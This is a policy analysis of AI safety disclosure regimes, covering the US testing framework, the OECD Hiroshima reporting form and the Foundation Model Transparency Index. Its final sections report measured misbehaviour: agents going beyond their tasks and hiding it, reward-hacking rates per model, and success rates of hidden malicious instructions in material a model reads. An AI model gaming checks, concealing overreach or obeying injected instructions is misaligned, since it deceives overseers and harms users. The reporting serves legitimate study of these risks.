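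Usage data could also supply the exposure figures needed to interpret incident counts, but the New Delhi wording doesn't guarantee that. A company could keep its promise by publishing percentages, such as the share of conversations about programming, without giving the total number of conversations. Companies may also sort usage into different categories. Readers could then compare each company's figures with its own earlier ones, which is what the pledge mentions, but couldn't add them up across companies.

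### The US testing framework

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks developers to give the federal government early access to their most advanced models. The access lasts up to 30 days, down from the 90 officials had considered, according to the legal site Mondaq. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using it to create a licensing system. Mondaq adds that participation may be close to compulsory in practice, because companies that decline risk national-security scrutiny and damage to their reputations.

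This arrangement could produce more comparable data than any of the others. *CAISI Letter* (Budd, 2026) quotes the order's instruction to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber capabilities of advanced models. If the government runs the same tests on every company's models, the results will be comparable by design, unlike those in system cards, but the public will not see them.

The public also no longer gets assessments from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. In June, officials told CAISI to stop publishing them while the government carried out the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI kept testing models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that argued for preserving CAISI's power,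 so the pressure for secrecy in this case came from the government, not the industry.

Officials had finished the framework for these reviews by the start of August and briefed a group of companies on August 4. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies with access to the details. Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune the same day that the White House had no plans to make the framework public. Firms that officials didn't brief may stay out of the reviews because they know too little about the process, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*.

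Outsiders can't tell which companies take part in the reviews. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results, or even say that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process "productive". If another company says nothing, it may have refused, taken part without saying so, or had no model to submit.

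Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four federal bodies on 1 September. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026), it argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products, and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public. The White House responded that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret, and a spokesperson said it had no intention of broadcasting everything unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

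The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration then declined to produce the key documents. On 30 October the administration sent Protect Democracy an index showing that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a blog report on the index, lists the seven-page framework, a seven-page draft executive order, and 28 messages to AI companies. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, confidential business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

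According to the index, the 28 messages name "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government explained that it drew those names from confidential customer lists submitted to the national cyber director's office. The earliest message dates from 25 June, more than a month before officials finished the framework. Companies and the government were therefore already exchanging information on terms that outsiders could not read. The blog reports finding no court ruling on whether the government may withhold the records.

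### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft's chief executive attended but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

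The accord has four layers. A company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses the safeguards, and an independent committee of the board receives the findings and makes sure the company fixes any problems. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord* quotes the accord's aim of giving customers and the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended".

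None of the four layers involves publishing anything. An auditor could find a serious fault and the board committee could have it fixed without the public ever knowing. Private audits may still make AI safer, since they can be franker and therefore more useful than public ones, but they give outsiders no data to compare. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, although its text states that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

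### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, the most detailed promise of public reporting since Seoul. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026), a Turkish news report based on a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, lists the companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

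Developers of advanced models promised to report publicly on their systems' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to let qualified independent experts evaluate the systems. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in standard formats and collect them in one public repository, according to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026). They promised stronger notification and early warning for serious incidents, including cyberattacks and possible losses of control over AI.

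A shared format would address the main weakness of the Seoul frameworks and of system cards, which is that each company designs its own. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?* makes the same point about comparing models. But somebody still has to write the format, and companies will have a say in which results are too sensitive to publish. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) observed that the French presidency's announcement gave neither a timetable nor sanctions. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work". Mistral's signature gives his worry some support, since METR's December 2025 list still had the company among those without the framework it had promised in Seoul.

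The Paris Call also has limited coverage. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the governments of the United States and China did not sign it. xAI did not sign it either. Google, Meta and xAI did sign Trump's accord, which does not ask them to publish anything. Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. Even if every signatory of the Paris Call kept its promises, the repository would contain no results for Google, Meta or xAI models unless those companies chose to contribute or someone else tested the models.

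## What did the OECD find when it combined voluntary reports?

In September 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, published an analysis of voluntary reports from 20 organisations in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. The process is the best test so far of a standard form for voluntary disclosure because every participant answers the same questions. The analysis describes the kinds of safety practices the organisations use, but its summary doesn't give the number that use each practice or any measure of how well the practices work.

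### How the form works

The G7 governments started the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023. That December their digital ministers adopted a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) recount in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology.

The code lists 11 actions. Developers should look for risks and reduce them before release, and monitor for misuse and incidents afterwards. They should publish what their systems can and can't do, share information about incidents, and disclose how they manage risk. The other six actions cover security, labels for AI-made content, safety research, work on global problems such as climate change, technical standards, and the protection of personal data and intellectual property.

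In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor whether organisations follow the code. The OECD tested a draft form that summer with 20 organisations from 10 countries, including AI developers, start-ups, universities and auditing firms, according to the UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). The final form opened on 7 February 2025.

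The OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* had 39 questions in seven sections. The first question asked organisations how they "define and/or classify different types of risks related to AI". Others included "How do testing measures inform actions to address identified risks?" and "Does your organization share and report incident-related information publicly?"

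Only one of the 39 questions, on whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks, called for a yes or no. The other 38 took free text of any length. None asked for the number of incidents, tests or models, so even a complete set of answers would not provide rates to compare.

Organisations submit the form online and confirm that their answers are accurate. The OECD publishes the answers in full under the organisation's name, and states that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them. Participants can submit at any time. The OECD encourages them to update their reports every year but can't require it, so the reports have no fixed cycle or deadline.

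### Why the count is 19, 20, 24 or 25

Documents about the first round give different totals, and the publication dates in the OECD's list of reports explain why.

| Date | Reports so far | Added since the previous row | Where the total appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of April 2025 | 19 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and 15 others | The OECD's first announcement |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital | The OECD's September 2025 analysis |
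| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues' study |
| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys | The OECD's later count |

Each total was correct on its date. But on the *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the web page where organisations now submit reports, the OECD describes its 2025 analysis as covering all 25. That can't be correct, because five of them arrived after the analysis was published. One of the five is from Amazon, a large AI developer, so the analysis doesn't cover Amazon's report, although the web page implies that it does.

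The more serious gap is that Meta, xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developer DeepSeek did not submit reports. Chinese companies cannot submit them, because organisations must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has adopted the OECD's recommendation on AI. Bogen and colleagues found that even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the form, fewer than half filled it in. The results therefore have the selection bias of any voluntary sample.

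Even on a broad definition, only four of the 20 organisations in the OECD's analysis were frontier developers: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The others included telecoms companies, consultancies and a South Korean secondary school.

### What "most organisations" can hide

The OECD's September 2025 synthesis report, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, presents its results as "preliminary insights". A companion OECD article, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten main findings. It gives the number of participants but no other counts, and the findings use words such as "many", "most", "several" and "a small number" instead.

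Many organisations reported using AI tools and adversarial testing, such as red-teaming, to find risks. Most told users when AI was involved. Larger firms were trying out watermarks and other ways to trace AI-made content, but few others had adopted them. A small number were exploring security concerns about artificial general intelligence.

These statements are hard to apply to frontier developers, who made up only four of the 20 participants. A statement about "most" organisations, meaning at least 11, could be true even if none of the four did what it describes. The "small number" that worry about artificial general intelligence could include all four. Separate figures for frontier developers would have resolved both uncertainties.

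The OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, an earlier summary of the first 19 reports, found that all 19 participants reported managing risk in several layers, with technical safeguards, procedures and monitoring. Since both a secondary school and OpenAI reported this practice, readers can't use it to tell a careful developer from a careless one.

The synthesis is more useful for showing how practices vary. Companies that sell to consumers publish model cards, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclose information in contracts, which outsiders can't read. Organisations that build highly capable models set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Organisations commonly engaged with governments and universities, but less often with civil society groups. A regulator deciding what to ask for could learn from these differences without knowing the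 exact numbers.

Some of the OECD's claims go further than one round of reports can support. It wrote that investment in AI safety was growing, and an OECD press release (2025) opened by claiming that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more secure. There was no earlier round to compare the 2025 reports with, so the only evidence of growth in them was companies' descriptions of their own past, which nobody checked.

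Bogen and colleagues showed that features of these reports can be counted. Of the 24 they reviewed, 13 described company-wide practices, 10 mixed those with details about particular models, and one mostly covered specific models. Eight organisations wrote as developers of AI and six as users of it, while the other ten took a mixed or different approach. Two organisations can therefore answer the same question about different things, such as company-wide practices or a particular model.

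The researchers also found that most organisations didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out. Organisations described safety tests but rarely gave results, such as error rates. The researchers concluded that most answers were high-level and hard to verify. Brookings discloses that Google, Microsoft and Amazon are among its donors, and that one of the researchers had joined Amazon's cloud business by the time the study came out, but the criticisms apply to those companies too.

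### Three answers to the same question

The answers vary widely, for example on the form's first question, which asks how a company classifies risks. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers it in one sentence, referring readers to the "Risk Identification" section of the Transparency Hub on its website. Google's and OpenAI's reports of the same title (both 2025) answer it at length.

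| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of answer | 17 words | About 225 words | About 340 words |
| Kinds of risk | None listed | Safety, privacy, security, transparency, accountability | Eight areas, from model behaviour to use by third parties |
| Capability thresholds | None listed | One set for misuse, one for deceptive alignment | "High" and "Critical" |
| What happens at a threshold | No answer | No answer here | Safeguards before release ("High") or before further development ("Critical") |

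Deceptive alignment means that an AI system appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. A reader can learn from Google's and OpenAI's answers that both companies use capability thresholds, but neither answer defines a threshold precisely enough to tell which company would act first if both had the same model. Google also describes its safeguards under a different question, so a reader comparing answers question by question would miss them.

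Anyone who turned the table into data would wrongly record that Anthropic has no capability thresholds. The thresholds are in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic mentions later in the report. In 33 of its 39 answers, Anthropic did little more than refer readers to its own web pages. The company had already published the information and may have seen no reason to repeat it. But it also wrote that it updates the Transparency Hub with each new model, so a reader who follows one of those references today may find a later version than the one Anthropic meant in April 2025.

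Bogen and colleagues found that about a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, especially larger firms that had already published a lot. They observed that companies under intense public scrutiny may give less detail on the form even though they have the staff to give more.

A report's length is a poor guide to how much the company disclosed. Bogen and colleagues' table of reports lists Anthropic's at 10 pages, Google's at 28, OpenAI's at 30 and Microsoft's at 60. MGOIT, a Romanian company with fewer than 10 employees, filed 22 pages. The second-longest report, at 43 pages, came from TELUS Digital, which marked several sections "not applicable" because it doesn't deploy advanced AI systems.

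Even where companies gave figures, they used different units. OpenAI reported that more than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, had tried to find weaknesses in its GPT-4o model. Google reported that some outside groups had tested Gemini 1.5 full-time and others for one or two days a week, but it didn't say how many testers there were or how many weeks they worked. These figures are not enough to determine which model had more outside testing.

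The yes-or-no question did produce comparable answers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all answered yes, so readers can tell that each company uses incident reports to some extent, but not how many it studied.

### What participants gained, and what they asked for

Participants told the OECD that writing a report helped them more than they expected. Technical, legal and executive teams had to talk to each other and agree on who was responsible for what. Companies could also compare their practices with those of their peers.

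Researchers at the University of Tokyo heard similar accounts when they interviewed 11 of the first 19 participants. *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, an OECD article about the interviews, reports that companies wrote for five audiences: international bodies, governments, business partners, the public and their own staff. Some companies wanted to show they were ready for future regulation, and others wanted to inform customers. Companies were often unsure whether to write about particular models or company-wide policy.

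The interviews covered only organisations that had finished the form, so they can't show what deterred the others. The benefits also went mostly to the companies. A developer may become safer because filling in the form led its lawyers and engineers to share information, but an outsider can't see that in the published report.

Participants asked for clearer guidance, drop-down menus and other structured options, separate questions for developers and users of AI, a shared glossary, and yearly updates to cover new risks. These changes would make the form easier to fill in and the answers easier to compare.

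When the Tokyo researchers presented a draft scoring system at a meeting in June 2025, several participants strongly objected. According to the OECD's summary, they argued that ranking the results could penalise honesty and deter companies from taking part. Muneki Nemoto of NTT, a Japanese telecoms company that helped design the form, takes a related view in the *HAIP Handbook* (2026), describing AI risk management as an area for collaboration, not competition.

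The worry about honesty is reasonable when a score rewards impressive answers, because a company that admits a weakness would do worse than one that leaves it out. It applies less to scores that give no credit for undisclosed information, such as those in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The objection also conflicts with the form's official purpose, which includes making safety measures comparable, because somebody will rank companies once readers can compare them. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with strong practices have less reason to take part if readers can't distinguish them from the rest, and that companies with weak practices have a reason to resist a comparison.

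### What Version 2.0 changed

The OECD tested a new form, the *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, with organisations from seven countries and launched it on 28 May 2026. It has 31 numbered questions, most with both tick-boxes and space for an explanation. Organisations state whether they develop models, build applications or use AI systems, and symbols beside each question show which of these groups should answer it.

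The question that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI answered differently now has tick boxes for whether a company has its own classification of risks, sets capability thresholds that trigger safeguards, follows outside frameworks or consults outsiders. If every model developer fills these in, the OECD can replace "many organisations" with a count and report it separately for model developers.

The new form also covers AI agents. Organisations state whether they develop or use agents and which controls they apply, such as limits on the tools an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, and logs of what it did. They can report a missing control by selecting "Not currently implemented" instead of writing an explanation. Another question covers the New Delhi promise on usage data.

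Tick-boxes make answers easier to count, but they can hide large differences. A company that hires outsiders to attack one of its models ticks the same box as one that does so for all of them. Companies tick the kinds of public documentation they publish "for any of your AI products", so a company that publishes test results for one product and nothing for the other nine can truthfully tick the box. Nearly every option describes something a company would like to be seen doing, and the OECD still doesn't check the answers.

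In version 2.0 of the form, companies state whether they keep records of incidents and who can report one, but there is still no place for the number of incidents. A company that had none therefore can't report zero. The form also has no question about hours of agent use or any other measure of exposure. It includes an optional question about the estimated staff time and money a company spends on compliance.

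### Who reported in 2026

By 30 November the OECD had listed 35 reports for 2026. Sixteen came from organisations that had reported in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other 19 were from newcomers, including Cohere. Nine first-round participants, the largest of which was Amazon, had not reported again. Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek were still absent.

When the OECD (2026) launched Version 2.0, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete a report, including Mistral and Amazon, and asked for submissions by 1 September from those that wanted to be in its next analysis. Only about 20 of the pledged organisations had a report listed by the end of November. Submissions remain open, so the others haven't missed a binding deadline, but the pledges were a poor guide to which reports would appear. About 15 organisations that weren't on the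 list of pledges also reported, including Anthropic.

The mix of participants also changed. No French organisation reported in the first round, but ten did in 2026, when France held the G7 presidency. Many of the newcomers are small companies that build or use AI applications. That fits the OECD's aim of attracting smaller businesses, but frontier developers now submit a smaller share of the reports, so any percentage for the whole group will be less informative about them.

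### Can the reports show change over time?

The OECD keeps both the 2025 and 2026 reports online, so readers can compare them for the 16 organisations that have reported twice. But the form changed between the two years, which makes many differences hard to interpret. Suppose a developer ticks the box for assessing risks from interactions between AI agents in 2026, but its 2025 report doesn't mention them. It may have started assessing these risks in the past year, or it may have already been assessing them and not mentioned it because the 2025 form didn't ask.

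The reports don't all cover the same period either. Anthropic's latest is for the second quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's and Microsoft's are for the third. All three have a publication date of 2 October, as do 28 others, which suggests that the OECD put them online as a batch. A developer can release a new model and change its safeguards between quarters, so reports from different quarters may describe different stages of the industry.

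A cleaner comparison will be possible when the same companies complete Version 2.0 a second time, in 2027 if they follow the suggested yearly schedule. The OECD would have to keep the questions the same, but participants asked it to update them every year to keep up with the technology. Bogen and colleagues propose a compromise in which a core set of questions stays the same and the OECD can replace other, separate parts. They also suggest that companies update their reports after a major incident or a big jump in capability instead of at fixed times. This would make individual reports more current, but the reports would again cover different periods.

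The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports submitted by 1 September 2026. It can include at most 31 of the 35 reports, because the four newest are for the fourth quarter, which began a month after the cut-off.

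## What information is missing across the industry?

Developers publish very few usable figures on how they train their models, how they use them internally, or how much other people use them after release. The OECD's form is a poor way to find these gaps because companies choose what to write in it. Some researchers instead start with a list of facts the public might need and check which ones each company has published.

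### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index three times since October 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as usage rules and monitoring. Each indicator is worth one point, so a company gains as much by publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as by disclosing how much energy it used in training, which almost none did.

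The index scores one flagship model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 or Anthropic's Claude 4. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report, and seven agreed. One company that declined said it wasn't an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. The researchers used public documents to write reports on six more companies, including Anthropic and xAI. They searched by hand and with an AI agent. The agent found information they had missed for an average of 13 indicators per company, so some information that seems undisclosed is just hard to find.

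Two researchers separately scored all 1,300 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 89% and settled the rest by discussion. Each company then had a week to start responding to its scores, and many exchanged emails or met with the researchers. On average, companies clarified, corrected or added to their disclosures on about 19 indicators, which raised the average score by almost 10 points.

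This stage also helped bring out new information. Most of the White House signatories had scored zero on protecting model weights. In the 2025 index, 8 of 13 companies earned the point for disclosing how they protect theirs, partly because the index prompted some of them to disclose more.

A company can earn a point without publishing a figure. For example, a company that relies on a cloud provider for its energy data can earn the point by naming the provider and stating that it doesn't have the number.

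### Did companies become less open in 2025?

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Indicators | Who wrote the reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Original 100 | Researchers |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Same 100 | Companies |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.7 | 95 | 55 new, 36 revised, 9 unchanged | Companies (7) and researchers (6) |

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, to 95 for IBM. The next highest were Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), which, like IBM, sell mainly to businesses and don't train the most capable models. Among the large developers, Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31.

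The average fell by 17 points from 2024 to 2025, but much of that fall came from scoring a different set of companies. The four companies new to the index averaged 21.5. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell by only 5 or 6 points. Among those nine, Mistral fell from 55 to 18, Meta from 60 to 31 and OpenAI from 49 to 35, while IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer from 56 to 72.

Even the smaller fall is hard to interpret, because the researchers replaced or revised 91 of the 100 indicators and made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a general description of what its model can do, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to improve. A company could therefore publish the same documents in both years and lose points.

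The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the six that didn't averaged 25. Wan and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to companies using their reports to release information that outsiders couldn't have found. But companies that decline to write a report may also be more secretive in general. On six indicators that anyone can check, such as whether the model's weights are public, the companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 points and the others averaged 3.5. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, which may explain part of its fall. Meta wrote its own in both years.

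The best evidence that some companies became less open is that they stopped disclosing particular facts. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, its training compute and its energy use. The share of companies contacted by the researchers that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by the research centre behind the index.

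Stanford's AI Index 2026, a yearly survey of the field, also reports that the average score fell, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026). But the AI Index takes its scores from the transparency index, so it isn't independent confirmation.

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) announced the 2025 edition on 9 December 2025, and the researchers had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. In October 2026, Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian news article, still treated the 2025 edition, the third, as current. The latest scores therefore describe models that developers have since replaced, and they date from before California's law took effect.

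### Training data

Only five of the 13 companies disclosed how much data they trained on: Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer. Only IBM disclosed which data it licenses from others, although the press has widely reported such deals. No company disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it uses to measure its model's abilities, so readers can't tell whether a high score reflects ability or the presence of test answers in the training data.

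Developers that let anyone download their models are not much more open about training data than other developers. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that none of the 16 notable downloadable releases it checked in August 2026 came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

Companies usually measure training data in tokens, which are short pieces of text. AI21 Labs, for example, reported 1.2 trillion in 2024. Adding such figures together wouldn't show how much data the industry uses, because companies split text into tokens differently and many collect the same web pages.

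In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain why missing information about training data matters for safety. Removing certain material from the data can keep a model from learning dangerous skills, such as knowledge about biological threats, but outsiders can't assess this if they don't know what the data contained. According to the report, companies have legitimate reasons for secrecy, including security and intellectual property, but secrecy can also hide the use of copyrighted or unlicensed material. Three of the report's writers also worked on the 2025 transparency index, so the two sources are not fully independent.

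### Training compute

Laws in California and the EU use training compute to decide which developers they cover, but Wan and colleagues credited only IBM and Writer with disclosing it. The most secretive companies were those whose models probably took the most compute, based on estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

Companies that disclose anything about the computing used to train their models report it in different units. Meta reported that training its Llama 4 models took 7.38 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s. AI21 Labs reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but that count doesn't show how long they ran. Converting Meta's figure into operations requires knowing how close the chips ran to their maximum speed. An H100 can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second in the number format usually used for training. At a quarter of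 that speed, Meta's training would have taken about 7 × 10^24 operations, and at half speed about 13 × 10^24.

Anthropic recently said that most of its 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations, but it gave only this upper limit and didn't name the models, so the figure can't be added to a total.

The figures also differ in what they include. IBM put the total cost of one of its Granite 3 models at $10 million. Only $2 million of that went to the final pre-training run, the main stage of training, and the rest went to data processing, experiments to find good settings, and later training. Writer reported $7–8 million for its model, with $6 million for computing and about $1.5 million for research and development. Both companies are unusually open, but their categories don't match, so even their figures can't be compared line by line.

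Google said it withheld exact compute figures because competitors could combine them with other details to work out its methods. IBM's openness only partly counters this argument, because a company with a $10 million model has less to lose from disclosure than one at the frontier.

### Energy

Ten of the 13 companies disclosed none of the key information about the environmental effects of training. IBM and Writer disclosed energy and water use. Meta published only carbon emissions, and gave two figures for the same training: 1,999 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent based on the local electricity supply, and zero after counting its clean energy purchases. In 2024, AI21 Labs had reported energy use of 570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours and carbon emissions of 2 to 300 tonnes.

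Some companies publish the environmental impact of an average chatbot exchange instead of their total impact. Calculating the total also requires the number of exchanges, which most companies keep secret. The 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues doesn't provide these figures, because it leaves out environmental effects to concentrate on risks from the most capable models.

### Internal use

Bengio and colleagues point out that leading AI companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. The transparency index reveals little about these systems, because it scores one public model per company and has no indicator for how much a company's own staff use its models.

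Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades companies on safety, credited Google DeepMind with adding internal use of its models to its safety framework. They urged OpenAI to assess the risks before staff start using a model widely, instead of afterwards. These judgements concern how companies plan to manage internal use and don't measure how much of it there is.

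Anthropic's count of decisions by its internal agents can't be converted into hours of work, because one decision might be a single step in a task that takes minutes or days.

### Use and effects after release

No company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model. On average, companies earned 25% of the points for usage data and 29% of those for impact, which covers who uses a model and in which products. Writer earned every point for usage data, but Wan and colleagues note that both Writer and IBM reported lacking key information about how their business customers use the models. A company can therefore earn a perfect score for usage data even when key information about usage is unknown.

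Wan and colleagues describe Anthropic as a leader in this area for its analyses of how people use Claude, but these analyses mainly give shares of conversations, not totals. Other companies sometimes announce how many people use their products each week, but adding those numbers would double-count anyone who uses two chatbots. Bengio and colleagues say only that the leading systems together have at least 700 million weekly users.

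Bengio and colleagues found good documentation that people use AI for scams, fraud, blackmail and fake intimate images, but only limited systematic data on how common or severe these harms are. Developers have some of the missing information in their logs. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026), a paper on access to evidence in legal disputes, describes logs as the primary source of information about how an AI system behaves in practice. However, a developer may see someone write a fraudulent email but not whether a victim sent money.

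The Future of Life Institute's reviewers praised OpenAI for publishing regular reports on malicious users it has stopped. The reports cover the misuse OpenAI caught, so readers can't calculate from them how much it missed.

### Incidents

Most public counts of AI incidents come from databases that people or software build largely from press reports. Their totals differ enormously.

| Collection | Number of incidents | What it contains |
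|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | 233 in 2024, 362 in 2025 | Events that people submit, mostly from news reports, and editors review |
| OECD incident monitor | Up to 435 a month, with a recent average above 300 | Events that software identifies in news articles |
| METR's list | 44 in total | Cases in which AI agents clearly acted against their users' intentions |

The figures for the first two come from the AI Index, as reported by Help Net Security. At its recent pace, the OECD's monitor would collect about ten times as many incidents in a year as the AI Incident Database did in 2025. The two projects search differently and define an incident differently, so the OECD isn't necessarily finding ten times as much harm. Their totals can't be added, because many events appear in both. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much narrower. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly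 went beyond its task and how much it tried to hide this, and 25 of the 44 cases involved both.

These collections can prove that a kind of event has happened and alert officials to a new problem. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from an OECD study of incidents in the media, which found growing coverage of faked images and audio, child safety, cyberattacks and fraud. But journalists' interest in each subject changes over time, so an increase in reports may reflect more attention rather than more harm.

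Press-based databases also can't provide incident rates. The AI Incident Database grew by 55% from 2024 to 2025. If people used AI twice as much in 2025, reported incidents per use fell by 22%, but nobody has the data on total use needed to check this.

The press also rarely hears about events inside a company, or about attempts that its monitors stopped. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI, points out that developers have detailed logs of their own systems' failures but can't see failures elsewhere in the industry. Press databases cover many companies but contain little detail about each event. They are also a poor guide to whether anyone fixed the problem. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), only a small fraction of reported AI incidents lead to a response that outsiders can observe.

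Developers' own counts are also incomplete. Criminologists use the term "dark figure" for crimes that never enter the records, and *Deviant Machines* (2026) applies it to AI. OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of the samples in the runs behind two cases it reported. If the company chose those samples at random, the true number of such events would be about five times the number it found. If it focused on the riskiest samples, the multiplier would be smaller, so outsiders need to know how it chose them.

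### What outsiders can measure for themselves

Outsiders can run the same test on every model they can access, so a company can't avoid comparison by leaving a reporting form blank. Gray Swan (2026), an AI security company, launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker on 1 December 2026 with 17 standard tests, or benchmarks. One measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent exploits a flaw in how its work is checked instead of doing the task.

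Cheating rates varied widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were both at 4.1%, according to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

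Google did much better on another benchmark, which hides malicious instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers who made up to 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against its Gemini 4 Argon, the lowest rate of any model, and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

These results allow comparisons within one test but not between testers. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety has its own cheating benchmark, CheatBench. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Opus 5.5 had the lowest cheating rate on it, at 11%, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%. Any OpenAI model on CheatBench must therefore have scored 39% or higher, but OpenAI models took the first four places on Gray Swan's test. The two organisations set different tasks and may have tested different versions.

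UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the scope of a task or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another AI model to find such actions and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model can miss some.

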